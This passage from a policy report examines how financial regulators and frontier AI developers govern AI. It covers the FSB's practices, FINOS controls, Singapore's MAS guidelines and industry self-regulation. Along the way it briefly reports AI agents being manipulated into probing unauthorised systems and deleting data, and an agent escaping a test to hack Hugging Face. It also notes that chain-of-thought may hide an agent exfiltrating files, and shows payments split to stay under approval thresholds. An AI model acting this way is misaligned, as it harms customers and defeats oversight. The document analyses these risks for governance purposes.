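3. **Risk management:** add AI to existing risk processes and keep records of its use.
4. **Adaptability:** update skills, governance and safeguards as the technology changes.
5. **Risk assessment:** judge how important and how risky each use is, before and after deployment.
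6. **Selection:** choose models that suit the task and its risks.
7. **Data:** keep data accurate, complete and secure.
8. **Explainability:** understand how systems reach their results, and add safeguards where that is difficult.
9. **Performance:** test and monitor systems regularly.
10. **Human oversight:** supervise each system according to its risk, complexity and autonomy.
11. **Cyber security:** prepare for attacks that involve AI.
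12. **Suppliers:** manage dependence on outside AI companies.

The largest reported changes concern AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, says the FSB called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. The FSB also told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

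The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible, because an agent told to clear a backlog of fraud alerts might close them all unread, which an employee would know not to do. One case study in the report describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

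As with the American banks' framework, firms still set their own thresholds. Even a strict threshold, such as requiring approval for any payment above £1,000, could fail if it applied only to single payments. An agent could make 100 payments of £999 and send £99,900 without approval. The bank would also need to limit the total, much as trading firms limit both the size of each order and the overall position.

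### Requests and results

More than 120 organisations and individuals responded to the draft, according to the list in FSB (2026). Most were financial firms, their trade associations, or companies selling technology and advice. The list also includes two public-interest groups, Finance Watch and Better Markets, a banking law centre at the University of São Paulo, and 17 people who wrote independently.

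The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and securities firms, was broadly satisfied with the draft. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond markets, wanted it to say more about staff. Among the individuals who responded, Andrew Devin wanted firms to be able to prove that relying on AI was justified at the time of each important decision. A respondent listed as Ekrem N wanted the draft to display more prominently its reminder that firms must still obey local law.

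Press reports describe the main revisions but not every edit, so some requests have no clear result.

| Respondent | Request | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| FINOS | Basic controls for AI agents, including human approval checkpoints | Similar change: triggers for human approval |
| FINOS | Recognition for open control libraries that software can read | No reported change |
| FINOS | Records of an agent's decisions and actions in place of "chain-of-thought logging" | Unclear: the FSB revised its advice on documentation and transparency |
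| GFMA | Support for the focus on outcomes and for letting firms adapt existing processes | Kept: firms can still adapt the practices |
| ICMA (2026) | Possibly a separate practice on workforce planning | Not adopted as a separate practice |
| Devin | Evidence that relying on AI was justified when the firm made the decision | Unclear: the FSB revised its advice on documentation |
| Ekrem N | More prominence for firms' duties under local law | No reported change |

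FINOS's argument about logging deserved to succeed. FINOS argued that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, may not reflect how the model reached its result. In the loan example, the agent could write a reasonable explanation while sending files to a criminal. A record of the files it opened and the messages it sent would be better evidence.

FINOS also made a more self-interested request for recognition. It wanted the FSB to encourage firms to adopt lists of risks "maintained by neutral open-source consortia", and offered its own as an example. If the FSB had agreed, FINOS could have changed the list that international guidance referred to by updating its catalogue, as the card networks can change the law in Nevada. Still, the request had merit, because common controls would let supervisors compare banks more easily.

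### How much the comparison proves

The match on human approval is weak evidence that FINOS influenced the FSB, because many others may have asked for the same thing. The FSB attributed its stronger advice on agents to feedback, financial firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks of agents. Recent events had also changed the debate. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of several incidents that worried policymakers, according to The Express Tribune.

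Suppose the FSB had a 70% chance of adding approval triggers without FINOS's submission and an 80% chance with it. In 100 such consultations with a submission, the triggers would appear 80 times, but 70 of those times they would have appeared anyway. FINOS would have made the difference in only ten of the 80 cases where the final text matched its request.

A failed request is easier to identify. ICMA suggested a separate practice on workforce planning, but the final list has none. FINOS used the phrase "synthetic employees" in its submission without objecting to it, so it probably had little influence on the FSB's decision to remove that recommendation.

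The comparison also starts too late to capture all the industry's influence. The FSB's consultation draft drew on information from financial firms and their technology suppliers, and its case studies came from firms' own experience. If a company persuaded officials to leave something out before June, neither the draft nor the final text would show it. Earlier drafts and meeting records would be much better evidence, as would an unusual phrase that appeared in only one submission and then in the final report.

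### How voluntary advice could reach a bank

In its draft, the FSB described the practices as a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard, although it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. It also allowed smaller firms to apply only the practices relevant to them. The final practices are also voluntary. GFMA welcomed the flexible approach, but the FSB had chosen it before the consultation began.

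National regulators could give the practices more force by copying them into their own guidance or by having examiners use them to interpret existing duties. If the law requires a bank to manage its operational risks, for example, an examiner could ask why an agent that makes payments has no approval trigger. An international bank might then apply the strictest regulator's interpretation everywhere, to avoid running different systems in each country. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision, partly because they bring together expectations already emerging among major regulators.

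The officials who led the work are well placed to make this happen. GFMA (2026) addressed its letter to Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who chaired the committee responsible, and Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, who led its AI group. But in April the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators had left AI agents out of their guidance on models, so American examiners may be slower to use the FSB's advice than Bowman's role would suggest.

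### The four answers

Banks, technology companies and their contractors wrote FINOS's controls, while national authorities wrote the FSB's practices with information from industry. Neither text is binding, but banks could contractually require their suppliers to meet FINOS's controls, and national regulators could use the FSB's practices in supervision. The FSB strengthened its draft on AI agents in a way that FINOS had also recommended, but there is no sign that it endorsed FINOS's catalogue of controls.

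Nobody has yet measured how FINOS's controls or the Financial Stability Board's guidance affect customers or successful attacks. Banks could start by running the same prompt injection tests before and after adopting FINOS's controls, then publishing both sets of results.

FINOS's controls probably improve security at banks that would otherwise rely on written policies, provided the banks also test whether the controls work. The industry doesn't seem to have weakened the FSB's advice during the consultation. Most respondents came from industry or sold services to it, but the reported changes to the advice on agents made it stricter. The bigger risk is that national regulators treat voluntary guidance as sufficient and leave each bank to decide when its AI agents need permission.

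## Singapore's AI handbook and supervisory guidelines

Since 2018, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has convened one industry group to help write principles for AI, another to turn them into tests, and a third to write a handbook on managing AI's risks. American bank regulators gave much less direction to the US banks' framework.

On 7 October 2026, MAS issued its own final guidelines on AI risk management, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They apply to every financial institution and to all forms of AI. Breaking them is not an offence, but MAS considers a firm's compliance with its guidelines when assessing how risky the firm is.

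### From 14 principles to a 173-page handbook

MAS published 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT, in November 2018. It developed them with a committee of senior people from industry, according to Fintech News Singapore. Four of the principles concern fairness. One is that decisions made with AI should not systematically disadvantage any person or group "unless these decisions can be justified." Another is that firms should have a justification for using personal attributes, such as age or nationality, as inputs. The other two call for regular reviews of data, models and decisions. None of the four specifies how large a disadvantage is too large.

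The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced a consortium called Veritas in 2019 to work out how firms could test their AI systems. Veritas began with fairness in credit scoring and marketing, according to *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* by the MAS official Li (2021). By February 2022, the consortium had 27 members and had published five white papers and an open-source toolkit, according to an MAS announcement on Mondo Visione.

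Project MindForge followed in mid-2023, when banks were starting to use generative AI. Six banks took part in its first phase, along with Google Cloud, Microsoft, Accenture, the banks' association and MAS, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann. They sorted the risks of generative AI into seven categories. Four extended the FEAT principles, and the other three covered law and regulation, the monitoring and stability of models, and the security of systems and data. The project's full white paper came out in May 2024.

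The second phase added insurers and investment firms, and covered older kinds of AI as well as AI agents. It produced a 26-page handbook for executives in November 2025, the same month that MAS published its draft guidelines. A 173-page operational handbook followed in March 2026, with case studies from firms including DBS, Prudential and BlackRock, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*. By then the consortium had 24 members.

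### One lender, two verdicts on fairness

A Veritas fairness assessment has five parts. The firm describes what the system is for, checks its data and models for unintended bias, measures any disadvantage, justifies its use of personal attributes, and reviews how it monitors the system. *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) explains that the people responsible for the system answer 18 questions and an independent assessor judges the answers. McCalman works at the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that helped write the method.

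Measuring disadvantage is the hardest part. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications from Singapore citizens and 1,000 from foreign nationals. These figures are invented, but HSBC considered foreign nationals' historically lower approval rates in a simulated case study for Veritas, according to the law firm CNPLaw (2021).

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals | Second rate divided by first |
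|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 | |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 560 (70%) | 408 (68%) | 0.97 |

The lender could compare approval rates. Under the commonly used four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from American employment guidelines of 1978, and lending regulators use it for screening, not as a safe harbour, according to *Algorithmic Fairness*. The lender's ratio is 0.75, so it would have to approve another 30 foreign nationals to pass.

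Or the lender could choose equal opportunity, a metric that compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. The ratio is then 0.97, and the same decisions pass easily. The lender could also keep the first metric and lower its threshold to 0.70, and the same decisions would pass.

A reasonable argument for equal opportunity is that a lender shouldn't have to approve people who can't repay. But the lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate. If 750 of the foreign nationals would have repaid, and the lender rejected all of the extra 150, it approved only 54% of the reliable ones. The ratio then falls to 0.78, which fails the test. A model that underestimates how many foreign nationals would repay, perhaps because they have short credit histories in Singapore, can therefore make its own decisions look fair.

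The firm chooses both the metric and the threshold. In the sample code for the Veritas toolkit, on PyPI's *veritastool* page, the user selects equal opportunity as the metric, sets a threshold of 0.43 and decides which groups to compare. The 0.43 is presumably an illustration, not a recommended limit. In an insurance example from Swiss Re, the insurer approved its own standards, including a 20% threshold based on the four-fifths rule.

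McCalman defends this freedom by arguing that people disagree about what fairness means, so no single measure could suit every system. He also notes that no jurisdiction had yet required particular measures. The assessor can then check whether the system meets the lender's stated aim, and outsiders can debate whether the aim was right.

That second step depends on publication, which is voluntary. Veritas's published case studies used synthetic or public data, because publishing an assessment of a real system would reveal sensitive information about a bank's customers and strategy. Banks in the group assessed their own similar systems in private. A rejected applicant therefore cannot learn which test her bank chose, let alone argue that it should have chosen another. MAS could fix much of this by requiring every lender to report a few standard ratios alongside its preferred one, without setting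 a pass mark for any of them.

### The handbook beside the guidelines

The handbook and the guidelines cover many of the same subjects. The entries below on inventories and risk ratings come from Linklaters' summary of the executive version for the handbook, and from Plenitude Consulting's *MAS Publishes Consultation Paper on AI Risk Management* (2025) for MAS's draft guidelines.

| Subject | The firms' handbook | MAS's guidelines | Stricter text |
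|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI | Be able to record and maintain core information on each use of AI | Maintain accurate inventories (draft) | MAS's, slightly, because it expects the record to be accurate |
| Rating risk | Assess how serious each use's risks are, match controls to them, and review before and after deployment | Assess how serious the risks are and match controls to them (draft) | Similar |
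| AI from suppliers | Firms are "typically considered to be accountable" for it | Firms are accountable for it (final) | MAS's |
| AI agents | Covers them alongside other AI | Cover them, with a consultation on further guidance due in 2027 (final) | Unsettled |

The difference in wording on suppliers is small but could matter in a dispute. Suppose a supplier updates a credit model overnight and the lender's approval ratio drops from 0.85 to 0.75. Fintech News Singapore warns that a firm may be running an update it never approved, with a contract that doesn't mention updates. The word "typically" in the handbook's line on accountability, which the article quotes, leaves room to argue that the supplier should answer for the result. MAS's final guidelines cover AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI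 under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The publication dates suggest that MAS and the firms worked in parallel. The executive handbook and the draft guidelines came out in the same month, and the operational handbook came out between the draft and the final guidelines. Formally, the firms follow MAS's lead. They wrote the handbook to support the guidelines and plan to update it to match them, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge*.

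The method of rating risk has a longer history, and firms developed it before MAS put it in its draft guidelines. In 2021 the Veritas group suggested sorting systems by their complexity, their autonomy, the effects of their mistakes and the number of people affected. In 2024 MAS reviewed how major banks managed AI, and that December it described banks that rated each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they relied on it. MAS's draft of November 2025 used the same three criteria.

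The criteria are good and, like those in the OCC's later guide, they don't assign a whole institution to a single stage. But the history shows that MAS took an important part of its guidelines from what large banks were already doing.

### What changed after the consultation

The clearest change from the draft is that firms have more time to comply. The draft gave them 12 months after MAS issued the guidelines, according to Linklaters. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version gives them until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on controls over the life of an AI system and on staff and other capabilities.

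The order makes sense, because a bank has to list and rate its systems before it can decide which to test most carefully. But a customer whose bank does only what MAS expects may wait almost three years after the draft for those controls.

The industry had less success on scope. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body for banks and investment firms, wrote to MAS in January (ASIFMA, 2026). It called the draft's definition of AI "overly broad" and argued that full governance would be disproportionate for minor internal tools, according to Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that the final guidelines still cover all forms of AI but let firms adapt their approach to the risks.

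ASIFMA also objected that the draft used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. The distinction matters because it affects what a bank's inventory shows. Suppose a bank uses one language model to summarise complaints, draft advertisements and check loan documents. Its inventory would have one entry if it counts models and three if it counts uses. A single entry might hide that the loan checks need much closer attention than the advertisements. The handbook's inventory avoids this problem by listing use cases.

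MAS has left the details on AI agents until later. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reports that MAS began working with financial firms on these safeguards in July 2026. By the time MAS consults on further guidance in 2027, firms may already be using safeguards they helped to write. That could give MAS evidence about what works, as Britain's voluntary refund code did for its regulator. It could also make safeguards the firms left out seem unreasonable.

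### Does MAS ask for more than banks already do?

The law firm Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, called the draft proposals generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but expected them to require "major compliance uplift exercises". ASIFMA's complaints also suggest that the draft would be demanding, since a trade body has little reason to object to a text that changes nothing.

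Neither Linklaters nor ASIFMA offers strong evidence about the largest banks. Linklaters was writing about financial institutions in general. ASIFMA objected to governance of minor tools, which has little bearing on whether MAS asked enough of systems that decide on loans. The draft built on MAS's 2024 review of major banks and its discussions with firms, according to Fintech News Singapore. The banks in that review probably have much less to change than an insurer that has never listed its AI systems.

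MAS saw what careful banks did and now expects it of everyone, which is a sensible way to raise minimum standards. But a regulator is unlikely to find a useful safeguard this way if no bank has adopted it. For example, banks have little reason to volunteer for a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates, so reviewing good practice would probably never reveal one.

MAS's reviews are still the best outside check on what firms do with AI, because a supervisor can demand documents that a researcher would never see. In 2022, MAS reviewed selected firms' fairness policies and how well they worked in actual uses of AI, according to the compliance firm Waystone's *Regulatory Updates June 2022*. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* summarises the list of good practices that came out of the 2024 review, including independent checks before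 a bank deploys a system. MAS encouraged all firms to consult the list and said it was considering guidance for them.

But MAS isn't a neutral judge of this arrangement, because it convened the consortia whose methods the firms use, and part of its job is to help the financial industry grow. MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026) announced a new institute to speed up the adoption of financial technology. An official who has spent years encouraging banks to adopt AI may find it awkward to conclude that they shouldn't use it for some decisions.

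Customers had no obvious representative in the work. Rajah & Tann sort MindForge's second-phase members into banks, insurers, capital market firms, industry associations, and technology and consulting partners. Smaller financial firms were at least indirectly represented by the associations, which include one for fintech companies. These smaller firms also benefit from the guidelines' flexibility, although a small lender is as accountable as DBS for a supplier's model.

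The public could comment on MAS's draft, but by then the firms had been working on the subject for years. Commenters included ASIFMA and the Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade body, which sent *Consultation Paper on Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). MAS could invite the Consumers Association of Singapore to help write the safeguards for AI agents before it consults on them in 2027. Someone who handles customers' complaints might ask what happens when an agent moves money to the wrong account, and who has to prove that it did.

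### The four answers

MAS wrote the principles and guidelines with advice from industry, and firms wrote most of the methods for meeting them, with MAS involved. The guidelines carry weight because MAS supervises the firms. The handbook has no force of its own, but a firm that follows it will find it easier to explain its practices to an examiner. MAS kept the banks' way of rating risk, made firms more clearly accountable for their suppliers' AI, and gave all firms more time to comply with part of the guidelines.

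Nobody can yet measure the effect on customers, because no part of the guidelines applies until October 2027. MAS could start collecting lenders' approval rates for different groups now, using the same metrics for every lender, and compare the rates before and after October 2028.

The guidelines will probably raise minimum standards, mainly at firms outside the consortium. Without the banks, MAS would probably have produced vaguer expectations more slowly, since it learned much of what it now asks for from them. MAS also sets the minimum itself, so the firms can't lower it by editing their handbook. However, MAS has less control over fairness than it appears to if lenders can still choose both the test and the pass mark.

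## Frontier AI developers' plan to set their own standards

Singapore's banks wrote their AI handbook for a regulator that already supervised them. American developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have no comparable regulator at home, although California and the European Union now legally require some of the companies' voluntary practices. In 2026, three of these companies sought a federally supervised industry body like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. When the White House did not create one, they began planning their own.

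### Voluntary policies become legal duties

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do. If tests showed that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger security before releasing it. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

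Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Among other things, the forum coordinates work on managing risk. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). But no law requires a company to join, and no government agency oversees the forum.

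In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

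The European Union's AI Act already placed duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and those that refuse must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

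| Practice | California's SB 53 | EU code | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Most of the content |
| Danger thresholds | Describe them | Define levels of risk and justify which are acceptable | Where the thresholds lie |
| Outside testing | Describe any use of outside assessors | Required, with exceptions | In California, whether to have any |
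| Security for unreleased models | Describe it | Meet a stated security goal | The methods |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether an event meets the definition |

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable without setting how much it must promise. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to three outside tests before each release, while another's commits it only to "appropriate" testing. If the first runs two tests, it breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but the second can run one and argue that it complied. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to promise less next year. The law allows this as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

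The EU code gives developers less discretion because officials can question whether a framework is good enough. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the companies' new body publishes a testing standard, California developers will therefore have to explain how they use it, although they won't have to adopt it.

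### What the first year of SB 53 revealed

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about what a company's own safety framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. OpenAI may have been right, but a company has a considerable advantage over its accusers when it interprets rules it wrote itself.

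Anthropic, by contrast, wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its 2023 policy as a voluntary document. Early in 2026 it dropped that policy's safety guarantee for new models. In a statement that Thomas quotes, the company said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. In California, a company doesn't need anyone's permission to revise a threshold, though it may have good reasons to do so, since early thresholds were partly guesses.

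The public has learned little about accidents through the law so far. Companies report incidents confidentially to the state's emergency services office, whose first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. The law also defines incidents narrowly, generally counting an event only if someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk comes about, or a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater danger of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so California may not have been entitled to a report. The EU code can require a signatory to report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days.

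SB 53 was still better than no law, since large developers must now have a framework and can be penalised for ignoring it. But it achieved less than SB 1047, the bill that California's legislature had passed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required outside audits starting in 2026. That year, the companies instead promised the White House that they would hire auditors voluntarily.

### A supervised body, from April to July

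Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026. His case starts from competition. Suppose two developers would both prefer to test each new model for six months, but either could test for two and release four months before the other. Each has a reason to cut its testing even if both think this is dangerous. A rule binding all developers would remove that advantage, just as the SEC's rule on order checks did for stockbrokers.

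In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scored above a set limit on a test of biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. Thomas wanted the government to give these powers to the Frontier Model Forum, which he called a "proto-SRO".

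Events in Washington soon made the companies more interested in a predictable system. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Also in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight of AI, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Google adopted the FINRA model and called its version a "FARO". OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests models.

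In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan for an industry-funded, federally supervised body. He told Axios that he wanted it working before the end of the year. Days later, news broke that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and check models' safety with help from industry. The president's chief of staff was reviewing the idea.

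Agreement seemed close enough that specialists began discussing the details. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, argued that design choices "being made right now" would decide whether such a regulator worked.

### The companies go ahead alone

The White House drafted but never issued an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The order stalled amid opposition to new rules from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from The Information, as relayed in Chinese by 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump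 personally against an industry standards body.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in discussions before 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

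The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have made. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources to keep up.

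Possible leaders include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Well-known leaders would draw attention to the authority, but its rules on voting, funding and penalties will matter more. The companies have not published any of these rules.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

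On 29 September, five days after that report, six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not on the list.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some in December with a White House task force, and Stan lists them:

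| Layer in the accord | What the companies promised in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
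| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Banks have long used similar layers, with one team running the controls, another checking them, and auditors reporting to the board. This can work well if each layer has a clear standard to check against. But the AI companies will hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could each have a different one. Auditors might accurately report that all six companies follow their own standards even if one company's controls are much weaker than the rest.

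Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a regulator, but they could sign this accord because it creates no new legal requirements and gives no other company a say over Meta's models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

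The White House has since kept some pressure on the companies. Its task force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

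If the 120 days began with the charter, they end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due. The officials deciding what to recommend would therefore have six finished company standards to consider. The accord also raises the possibility of turning its measures into law, so the companies have a strong incentive to write standards they would be happy to see in a statute.

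### How the plans compare with FINRA

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July plan | Planned authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade securities for the public | Not settled, but the rules would cover foreign models | Not settled, but Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round of evaluations | Six companies that chose to sign |
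| Funding | Fees from members | Mostly industry | Not announced | No central body, and each company hires its own auditor |
| Supervision | SEC | Federal government | None planned | None by a regulator, though a White House task force agreed dates with the companies |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Little detail | Not announced | None |
| Appeal | FINRA's council, then the SEC, then the courts | Little detail | Not announced | None |

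The items in the bottom two rows matter most because they determine what happens when a company disagrees with a rule. In Thomas's example of biological risk, the planned authority could write the test and certify the auditor who ran it. If the company then released the dangerous model anyway, the authority might expel it, but an AI company can do business without being a member, while a stockbroker generally can't.

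In his July article, Thomas tried to fill these gaps for a supervised body. His design has several parts:

- **Membership:** every company with a model above 10²⁶ operations must join, and the government supervisor can change the threshold.
- **Board:** independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry.
- **Funding:** companies that sell computing power pay a levy and pass on the cost, so no single developer can threaten to withhold its money.
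- **Rules:** the supervisor approves each one. It can also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's answer is inadequate.
- **Sanctions:** the industry body handles inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests. The supervisor concentrates on suspensions and large fines.
- **Appeal:** a company can go to the body's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

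In April he had proposed giving every member firm a seat on the board. By July he preferred elections, because a firm with a guaranteed seat could more easily push rules that hurt its rivals. Elections are an improvement, but with only a dozen companies, several of which invest in or supply one another, they would still leave a few firms with most of the influence.

### Speed, expertise and the reason to keep writing rules

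The companies' main argument, which is hard to dispute, is that they understand the technology and can update rules faster than a government can. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and federal pay rules make it almost impossible for the government to pay that much. A body with 200 such engineers would spend $200 million a year on them, about 15% of FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. A 0.2% levy on $100 billion of spending on computing power would cover it.

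Companies can write rules quickly, but Thomas expects an industry body without outside pressure to write one acceptable set and then stop. He therefore wants a supervisor that can step in, because he thinks companies would rather write their own rules than have them imposed. The planned authority has no such supervisor, though it faces some pressure from European regulators, state laws and the potential embarrassment of further accidents. That pressure may be enough to produce a first set of standards, but it is less clear that it would produce a stricter second set if the accidents stopped.

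The small number of companies would make problems easier to spot but penalties harder to impose. FINRA has to watch thousands of firms, while an AI body might watch a dozen, so a serious problem would be harder to miss. But FINRA can expel a small brokerage without much effect on its own budget or standing, whereas an authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic created would find it much harder to penalise one of them.

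### Companies outside the founding group

According to 李, some people in the industry worry that the planned authority would make it harder for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to compete or to help write the standards. Smaller developers had already complained in August about the White House's unpublished framework for evaluating models. Critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding "who gets a head start in the AI race" (Nolan, 2026).

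Thomas replies that the cost of complying would be tiny compared with the billions that a frontier model costs to train. That is true for a company training such a model from scratch, but less so for a start-up adapting someone else's open-weight model, particularly since he would make companies that deploy open-weight models responsible for testing them. He suggests that the government keep a register of approved open-weight models and pay for the tests, which would remove most of the cost. Companies using the models would follow the supervisor's rules but have no vote in the industry body.

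A standard could also exclude developers for reasons other than cost. Suppose the authority decides that a developer must be able to withdraw a model within 24 hours of discovering a dangerous flaw. Anthropic can switch off access to Claude, but a developer that has released its model's weights can't retrieve every copy, however responsible it is. The rule might still be justified, because a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw is a serious problem. But it would also remove competitors from the market, and outsiders would struggle to tell which effect had motivated the founders. Giving open-weight developers a vote would put their objections on the record, though it would not settle the matter.

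Meta's absence would do more damage. A standard for three companies does little about the race between developers if a fourth large one can skip the tests and release first. Meta has stayed out of most arrangements that would let others judge its models, including the EU code. But early in 2026 it did accept some outside scrutiny, joining Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a trial assessment of the danger that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment.

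### Legal doubts about both versions

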